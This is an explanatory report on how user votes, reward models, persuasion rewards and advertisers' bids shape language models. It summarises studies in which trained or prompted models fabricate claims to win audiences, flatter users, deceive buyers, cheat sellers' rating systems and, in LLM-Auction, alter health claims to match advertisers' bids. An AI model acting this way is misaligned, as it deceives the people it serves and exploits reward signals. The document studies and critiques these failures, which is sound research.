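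LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. *Arena's Leaderboard Changelog (2026)* records two further corrections in May 2026 for contests that begin partway through a conversation. One corrects for voters favouring the response on the left, and the other for the advantage a model had when the same company's model had written the earlier responses.

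These corrections reduce how much a company can raise its rank through formatting, but they don't change the votes. A reward model trained on uncorrected votes will still give higher scores to long responses. The style features also don't cover whether a response fails to correct a user's mistake, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters slightly preferred such responses.

### Reward models that exaggerate readers' tastes

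A reward model may favour such features even more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate it. They compared this version with a second rewrite that returned the feature to normal, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

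The models disagreed with that majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

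The reward models' training data may explain part of this. When only one response in a pair used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learns a small bonus for jargon will apply it everywhere, and even a tiny bonus decides the winner between two responses that are otherwise alike. These disagreement rates therefore show the direction of a reward model's bias but not its size.

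The researchers partly corrected the fault by adding training examples in which the exaggerated response lost. This cut disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering the reward models' scores on a standard test. The human verdicts came from only 100 pairs per feature, so the results for individual features are approximate. But the overall pattern means that some of the audience's apparent taste may come from the model trained to imitate it.

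### An arena run by a government

The French government has run a similar site since October 2024, for different reasons. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the project, describes the site as a way to collect scarce French-language data and teach the public about AI. By February 2026 the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes from unpaid volunteers. It originally relied on free computing credits from companies including Google and Microsoft, but now pays for access to the models.

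Its operator therefore has little stake in which company wins. The site also publishes its votes for everyone, so it doesn't give some developers privileged access, although many models' licences forbid training on their responses. It leaves out about 5% of conversations because they may contain personal data.

The French site has a disinterested operator, but its voters see the same thing as voters on the American site, two anonymous responses side by side. It also ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. A voter who cannot check the facts still has to judge by length, layout and tone. Termignon and colleagues call the ranking indicative and say it measures preference, not performance on particular tasks. They also note that it depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask. Many visitors come through schools and universities, and they may judge differently from the enthusiasts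 who vote on the American site.

The votes can still become a training signal. In a survey answered by 25 people who had requested the data, about a third said they used it to train models.

### Who pays for the Arena and sets its rules

The American site has moved in the opposite direction. It became a company in April 2025 and, according to the research firm Sacra, raised $100 million the following month. It began selling evaluations that September, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that it had raised another $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation. By October it had raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, and its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

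Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that the Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers receive samples of the underlying feedback along with their results, and that the company measured its early sales as a "consumption run rate". If customers pay according to use, the Arena earns more when they test more variants.

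The company says its position is structurally neutral, and it has a commercial reason to protect that reputation, since a leaderboard would be worth little if people thought its rankings were for sale. Singh and colleagues gathered their data before the paid service existed, so their findings cannot show whether payment has affected the rankings. They criticised unequal access but did not accuse the operators of falsifying votes.

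Arena sets its own rules and has adopted some of its critics' proposals. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it keeps a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested, a rule that addresses what went wrong with Llama 4.

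Singh and colleagues had also asked the Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. The policy requires neither. Companies may still test many variants, see the results privately and receive conversation data to improve their models. An unreleased model's score can count as stable after as few as 1,000 votes, the vote count with the larger inflation in the earlier table.

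The Arena has begun to measure more than preference. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, which uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to correct it. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A model that wins votes by sounding successful could do badly on that index, because the index measures what the agent did as well as whether the user was pleased.

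## Models trained to win simulated customers, voters and readers

Arena votes show which models people preferred, but not whether competing for those votes made the models less truthful. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by training models to win over a simulated audience and then checking the models' writing against the source material. The title refers to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which is about competition that turns into a race to the bottom (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, 2025).

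### How the contests worked

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to win people over while staying faithful to the source.

For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then chose between them 20 times, each time playing a different person, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. These simulated people saw only the two messages, so they could not check the claims.

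In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model learned to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience chose. Text feedback (TFB) also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, which meant unfair or deceptive practices in sales and numbers absent from the source in the other two tasks. El and Zou call such numbers disinformation. Each row below shows both the gain and the harm for one trained model.

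| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Misleading messages, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, RFT | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57% |
| Sales | Qwen, TFB | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama, RFT | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales | Llama, TFB | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen, RFT | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22% |
| Elections | Qwen, TFB | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
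| Elections | Llama, RFT | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections | Llama, TFB | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen, RFT | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media | Qwen, TFB | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama, RFT | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | −15% |
| Social media | Llama, TFB | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

Training also increased populist language in campaign statements, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

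### What the headline figures combine

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9% and 14.0%. The election figures mix two models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's under text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's under rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%, so the mixing understates the first harm and overstates the second. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and training method. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract listed on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference.

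The abstract also mixes units. It gives gains as percentage points above an even split, but harms as relative changes in rates that were mostly small. The 14.0% rise in misleading pitches amounts to about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and in two of those gradings Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

Qwen's disinformation rose 188.6%, from 17 posts to 49. That increase is too large to put down to chance, since it amounts to 3.1 percentage points and the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points with samples of this size. None of the increases in sales or elections exceeds its margin of error, though all eight are in the same direction.

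Dishonesty also doesn't explain most of the success. Even if every additional misleading message had been certain to win, when an honest one would have won half the time, that would account for only 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media and less than 0.2 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely won more often, and Llama's posts won more often while inventing fewer numbers. "Bargain" is therefore a misleading word for these results. The falsehoods look more like a by-product that the reward did not penalize, and a developer might be able to remove them without losing much of the gain.

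Some of the by-product may not come from the audience's preferences. Keeping the better of two messages can at most double the share with a rare feature, even if the audience always prefers that feature. This would raise the share of Qwen's messages with invented numbers from 1.7% to 3.3%, but both of its trained versions went higher. Fine-tuning itself may have made the model stick less closely to its sources. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages could have tested this.

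### What real shoppers preferred

El and Zou also recruited people to compare pairs of pitches for 49 products. In each pair, the original Llama wrote one pitch and the version trained with text feedback wrote the other. When asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy, people chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it won with the simulated audience.

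This suggests that the simulated shoppers' tastes resembled real ones. It doesn't show that people prefer deceptive pitches, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. The respondents also did not see the original product descriptions or spend any money, and El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or posts on people. The 925 choices came from only 38 respondents, so treating them as independent overstates the certainty.

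### How much depends on the audience and the judge

El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win, but the harms changed considerably. These are average relative changes across both models and both methods:

| Harm | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
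| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language | +10% | +19% |
| Invented numbers in elections | +25% | 0% |
| Invented numbers on social media | +71% | +9% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | +22% | −6% |

Part of the difference is probably noise. The untrained Llama's instructions did not mention the audience, yet its rate of invented numbers on social media was 7.8% in one set of tests and 5.9% in the other.

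The measured rates also depend on how the judge defined each harm. A post that changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80 counted as disinformation, and so would a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, but a false claim without a number would not. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with most, but 20 examples for each harm are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one or two per cent, which would be as high as some of the rates they were measuring.

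They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted sales and social media.

### Harder training and more fabrication

Imitating the winners of two-way contests puts only mild optimisation pressure on a model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applied much more. It turned 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into a game in which one language model plays the prosecutor, with three turns and a fixed list of evidence, and another plays a juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

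Against a juror who started at 10%, Qwen3-4B achieved an average rise of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 training steps. The larger Qwen3-8B started lower, at 0.37, and reached the same level. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in nearly every game when trained against this stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games when trained against a neutral one. Both models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not trained on.

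In this game, misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change of mind, but so was logical argument. The reward did not depend on which tactic changed the juror's mind.

Wei and colleagues also tested remedies. Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Training it to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at spotting them but barely changed its behaviour. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic cut their number by more than half, but the prosecutor's effect on the juror then improved by only 26 to 27%, compared with 76% and 132% in the original runs. The same model played the juror and identified the bad tactics, so it might have failed to flag falsehoods that persuaded it as the juror.

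*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar pattern in bargaining. Rewarding Qwen3-8B for its profit made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. Training buyer and seller together reduced the total benefit from trade.

By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in deception after training with either a reward for outcomes or one for deception in the business's favour. Before training, the model deceived 51% of the time when it had an incentive to, and the estimated rate rose by up to eight points afterwards. The paper cautions that these null results depend on the scale of the training.

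### Larger models

All these trained models are small, and the evidence on larger ones comes from experiments that did not change the models' weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts from a client who could not check their claims. Without being told to deceive, each model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of single-round bids. Ying and colleagues then let the models rewrite their strategies after competing. In a version that permitted deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56% as it made more false claims. GPT-4o served as both the client and the auditor.

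*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 frontier models running rival vending businesses for a simulated year. A classifier that checked factual claims against the simulation's records flagged 12.6% of 2,583 emails between the models, mostly for false statements. More capable models were not reliably more honest. The odds of an email being flagged were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. One co-author works at Andon Labs, which runs the simulation.

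These results make it unlikely that only small models are dishonest under competition, but they do not show how much training on sales would increase the dishonesty.

### Sellers with reputations and buyers who can check

El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice fabrications and punish them. Other researchers have built markets where that can happen.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings. Under competition, 63 to 80% of the features that the models added had no support in the product's record, even when the models were told to be honest. Simulated buyers preferred a listing with one invented feature to an honest one at least 80% of the time.

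The researchers then let complaints lower a seller's rating, and with it the seller's sales. This hardly changed the sellers' behaviour unless a seller whose rating had just fallen also received a note suggesting that it reconsider what it had been doing. When sellers kept a memory of that experience, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two worst models and by 17 and 34 in the others.

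A model trained on its sales might not need the note, because lost sales would directly reduce its reward. But the complaints arrive after the lie has won a sale, so a developer would have to reward the model for its sales over many rounds. Counting each sale separately, as El and Zou counted each choice, would miss the sales lost to complaints.

Ratings also help only if buyers use them. In the simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), dishonest sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they were three of the 12 sellers and 10 to 17% when they were nine. Buyers avoided most bad offers but did not systematically use the large gap in ratings between honest and dishonest sellers.

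In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave simulated buyers a way to challenge sellers' claims. GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. A seller earned $4 from a high-quality item sold honestly and $6 from a low-quality item sold as a better one. When ratings were the only check on sellers, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter.

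In a second version, sellers could back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer who found the claim false could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the deposit. An unchallenged false claim earned the seller $6 and an honest sale earned $4, so cheating earned less on average than honesty once buyers challenged more than 25% of these false claims. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and sellers and buyers both did better. During a simulated price war, however, deposits made little difference to cheating. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which deposits also reduced cheating by language models selling to human buyers.

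A deposit works because the buyer learns the item's quality after paying. Someone who buys a sleep supplement may never learn whether it helped, so they would have no grounds for a challenge. Both Yang and colleagues and Lei and colleagues also prompted their sellers rather than training them. A seller trained under these rules might become honest in general, or it might learn to lie only about what buyers cannot check.

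## A reward model trained to change political opinions

A far larger study than El and Zou's used real people instead of simulated voters, and a reward that depended only on changing their beliefs. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three online experiments in which British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to change their minds. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and had 42,357 participants, or 76,977 if people are counted each time they took part. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and its parent department helped to fund the work. The researchers declare no competing interests.

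Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The team then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate. On 198 test messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers had picked these messages from across the full range of accuracy, so agreement on ordinary messages may be lower.

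### How the reward model chose replies

The team built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 of the conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much the person's belief would change. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected El and Zou's election task as unsafe.

In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn (20 in the last experiment), and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With 12 drafts, this method, called best-of-N, can make a rare feature at most 12 times as common. The reward did not depend on whether a reply was true.

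The team also fine-tuned two open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The table shows the effect of each method and two other comparisons.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the reward model, against without | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models after imitation, against before | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
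| GPT-4o of March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Largest Llama told to fabricate, against told to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model made the Llama models about a third more persuasive, up from an effect of 7.3 points. With it, the smaller Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Accuracy fell modestly, with roughly one more false claim in every 45. For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that selecting among them made little difference.

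Training on persuasive material need not make a model less accurate, since the Llama models became more accurate after learning to imitate the dialogues. They may have improved because they were copying a more capable model, as some of the dialogues came from GPT-4o.

The reward model could also have done more damage if it had been able to choose the persuasion strategy. Each conversation had a randomly assigned strategy, such as telling stories or presenting facts, and the reward model chose only among replies written under that strategy. Otherwise, it might have favoured presenting facts, which was the most persuasive strategy and, in some models, by far the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard the gain in persuasion they measured as a lower bound.

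The two versions of GPT-4o differed far more than the models with and without the reward model did. The newer version dates from 27 March 2025, so it is probably the one OpenAI called GG internally and restored after withdrawing its flattering April update. OpenAI has not explained how their training differed. The comparison shows that a developer's ordinary training can make a model both more persuasive and less accurate, but it does not show that user ratings were responsible.

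### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They compared eight strategies, including appealing to the listener's moral values and supplying facts and evidence as instructed. The facts strategy worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

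Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Under the facts strategy, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Its accuracy under the facts strategy was 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so comparisons between experiments are unreliable. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two GPT-4o versions, because both were in the third experiment.

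To estimate the effect of combining every persuasive feature, the team used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They averaged 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. (Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 30.0% figure as 29.7% in the preprint.) Multiplying these averages gives about seven false claims per conversation instead of one, but also about 16 true ones instead of five.

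The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain therefore came from something else about the chosen replies, unless each claim mattered much more in these conversations.

An instruction to supply facts also does not make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to four models that argued with survey participants about immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect on the share of participants taking its side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and raised the effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok by less than two points each.

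*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support for the mechanism. In its experiments, AI systems and people tried to persuade the same kind of audience. The AI systems beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points on average. The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the limits changed more than the number of claims, and a long list may work simply because it is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener.

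### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues tested whether lying makes a model more persuasive by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. It became, if anything, slightly less persuasive, and the result makes a persuasive gain of more than about 0.3 points unlikely. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so it was a weak test of what heavy fabrication would do. The team also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

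The debater experiments suggest why. All claims together accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, as one would expect if false claims also persuade. Listeners hardly noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

If true and false claims are equally persuasive, a model gains nothing by replacing a true claim with a false one, but it still gains by adding false claims to a list of true ones. Suppose it knows 15 accurate claims that support its position and has room for 25. At 0.30 points per claim, the 15 accurate claims earn 4.5 points. Adding ten invented claims raises the total to 7.5 points and makes 40% of what the model says false. A feedback supplier that rewards changed minds can therefore reward falsehood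 even if it never scores a false claim above a true one, because it subtracts nothing for false claims.

In this example, a penalty of more than 0.30 points per false claim would make the honest list score higher. If the checker caught only half the false claims, the penalty would have to exceed 0.60. In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, prosecutors fabricated evidence when rewarded for convincing a juror. The researchers got their best results by combining a penalty like this one with a list of acceptable tactics and some training on honest examples.

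They also found that some of the fabrication was unintentional. Later versions of the prosecutor were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabricated claims, and worse still when asked during a trial. A penalty may therefore have to train the model to keep track of its evidence as well as report it honestly.

### When the position itself is false

Political issues usually have true claims on both sides. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion when one side has few true claims. American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

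| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it refuted them. Instructing it to be accurate reduced the effect of promotion by nearly two-thirds but left refutation about as effective as before. Requiring accuracy therefore makes the model much less persuasive when its position is false but has little effect when it is true.

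This complicates the idea that false claims are only a by-product. The conversations contained almost as many concrete, checkable claims with the instruction as without it (12.0 against 12.6, averaged over both directions), yet the case for the conspiracies became much weaker. When the position is false, much of the persuasion seems to come from false claims, probably because few true ones can replace them. However, the instruction may also have made the model argue more cautiously, and the researchers compared groups they had recruited separately.

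In the experiment without safeguards, participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy higher for new information and strength of argument than the one that refuted it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the promotion of conspiracies, even if they never measured belief. Some newer models have better safeguards, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the theories.

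### Who would pay for such training

None of these studies identifies a client that has paid to train a model on belief change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write that persuasive AI could strengthen large companies, political campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on influencing people. They add that it could instead help small charities and grassroots activists if it became cheap and widely available. Such groups may be able to use the method, because a reward model could make even the small Llama model competitive with GPT-4o.

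Fundraising offers the clearest evidence that persuasion has commercial value. In the same study, 18 canvassers from the British firm AppcoUK and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. A firm that earns its income from donations would have an obvious reason to use them as a training signal.

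But rewarding a model for getting people to act may teach it different tactics from rewarding it for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Building up from small commitments raised the rate by 20.6 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the strategies, success in changing opinions did not predict success in getting signatures. Training a model to get signatures might therefore do less to encourage piling up claims, and the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy found for opinions may not apply.

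Buyers would also have to get people to talk about their cause. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. Some voters' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose this policy partly because AI companies might want to promote it as an answer to job losses. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman has studied universal basic income.

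After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation about basic income moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about one percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on AI safety, paid for this experiment and the one by Chen and colleagues.

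The persuasive effect that buyers paid for would also fade. In the first of the large British experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would matter less to a campaign in the last weeks before an election than to one that wanted a lasting change in opinion. A seller needs to persuade a customer only until the purchase, and people who ask a chatbot what to buy have raised the subject themselves.

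## Advertising: when advertisers' bids become the reward

Advertisers will pay to reach people who ask a chatbot what to buy, and several AI companies now sell access to them. A company can do this in three ways. It can show a labelled ad beside an answer that the advertiser had no part in. It can instruct an already trained model, each time it answers, to favour paying advertisers' products. Or it can train the model on a reward that rises with advertisers' payments.

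Advertising corrupts the training signal directly only when advertisers' bids become the reward. Labelled ads and sponsor instructions leave the model unchanged, but they generate clicks, ratings and usage figures that a developer might later train on.

### Putting bids into the reward

In *LLM-Auction* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Hu and colleagues at Taobao and Tmall Group, part of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, designed and tested a system that trains on advertisers' bids. Most online ad auctions sell fixed slots on a page, but in LLM-Auction advertisers bid to influence the model's answer. The model receives the user's question and profile, 100 ads and a bid for each ad, and writes an answer with clickable ads worked into the text.

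For each answer, the reward is

reward = sum over ads of (bid × predicted click rate) − 10 × (number of ads)² − 500 if an ad is badly formatted

An advertiser pays its bid whenever a user clicks, so the sum is the company's expected revenue. The squared term discourages clutter, since the first ad subtracts 10 points, the second another 30 and the third another 50.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes ten answers to each of 12,000 questions, and users click on the ads or ignore them.
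2. A separate network learns from these clicks to predict how likely a user is to click each ad in a given answer.
3. The model writes five more answers to each question, with new random bids between 1 and 100, and the reward scores them.
4. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to any that scored more than ten points lower.

The resulting pairs look like ordinary preference data, but nobody has compared the answers. The "preferred" answer is the one that should earn more.

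Suppose someone asks which supplement will help them sleep. These invented figures show how four possible answers would score:

| Answer | Bid | Click rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the evidence for supplements is weak, with no ad | none | none | 0 |
| Recommends the better product | 20 | 60% | 2 |
| Recommends the worse product | 90 | 30% | 17 |
| Recommends the worse product and invents a clinical trial | 90 | 50% | 35 |

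If the model wrote only the second and third answers, the worse product would win by 15 points, enough to create a training pair, even though users would click on the better product twice as often. Adding the invented trial raises the reward by another 18 points. A 20-point penalty for false claims would outweigh that gain at this bid, but not at a bid above 100. An advertiser rich enough to bid more could therefore make lying increase the reward despite a fixed penalty. The worse product would beat the better one even with the penalty.

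The exact solution for RLHF also shows where money has the most influence. Zhao and colleagues use it to prove that, under ideal training, raising a bid never reduces an advertiser's expected clicks. The rate at which they rise is

change in expected clicks per unit of bid = variance of the click rate / charge for leaving the base model

where the variance is taken over the answers the model might give. If every likely answer treats a product the same way, a slightly higher bid changes little. It changes much more when the model could plausibly recommend any of several products, which is also when a user has most need of impartial advice.

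### What the training changed

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and tested it on 3,000 new questions. The clicks per answer and the earlier price per click in this table are calculated from their other averages.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per query | 70 | 171 |
| Ads per answer | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Share of ads clicked | 44% | 76% |
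| Clicks per answer | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| Average price per click | 36 | 92 |

The trained model showed fewer ads and got slightly fewer clicks per answer, but its revenue rose because the clicks went to advertisers who had bid more. An average price of 92 is about what would result if every clicked ad came from the top sixth of bidders.

Zhao and colleagues assigned the bids at random, so a high bid was no evidence that a product suited the user. In a real market it might be, because a seller whose product suits the question makes more sales per click and can afford to bid more. This is the usual defence of ad auctions, and it is strongest when buyers can judge what they have bought. If customers never find out that a sleep supplement is useless, its seller can bid as much as the seller of one that works.

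Some answers did improve. Asked about nourishing soups for children and the elderly, the untrained model added an ad for a sofa, while the trained one chose a vitamin supplement. But in another example, changing a bid changed both the product the trained model recommended and the health claims it made. A user asked for herbal teas suitable for older people. When the maker of a "progesterone tea" bid 1 and a ginseng seller bid 41, the model recommended the ginseng tea and said it would strengthen the body. When the progesterone tea's bid rose to 100, the model answered the same question by recommending that tea and said it supported "endocrine regulation".

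This reward does not measure truth. Zhao and colleagues stopped the model from changing the ads' titles, to keep them faithful, but it could write anything around them, and its instructions suggested adjusting that text to attract clicks. The model was also instructed that answering the question mattered most, but the reward did not measure whether it did so. Only the penalty for moving away from the base model protected accuracy at all. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such ads could mislead users, and say that future rewards should include factuality, faithful ads, disclosure and trust.

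Another copy of the same small model simulated the user's clicks. It based its decisions on whether an ad was relevant, fitted the text and had competitors, but it was not told to consider whether the claims were true. Its decisions matched those of human annotators on 75% of 703 ads. LLM-Auction therefore shows in simulation that a model can learn to follow bids, but the tests measured revenue and clicks, not whether the answers became less accurate.

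### Telling a finished model to favour a sponsor

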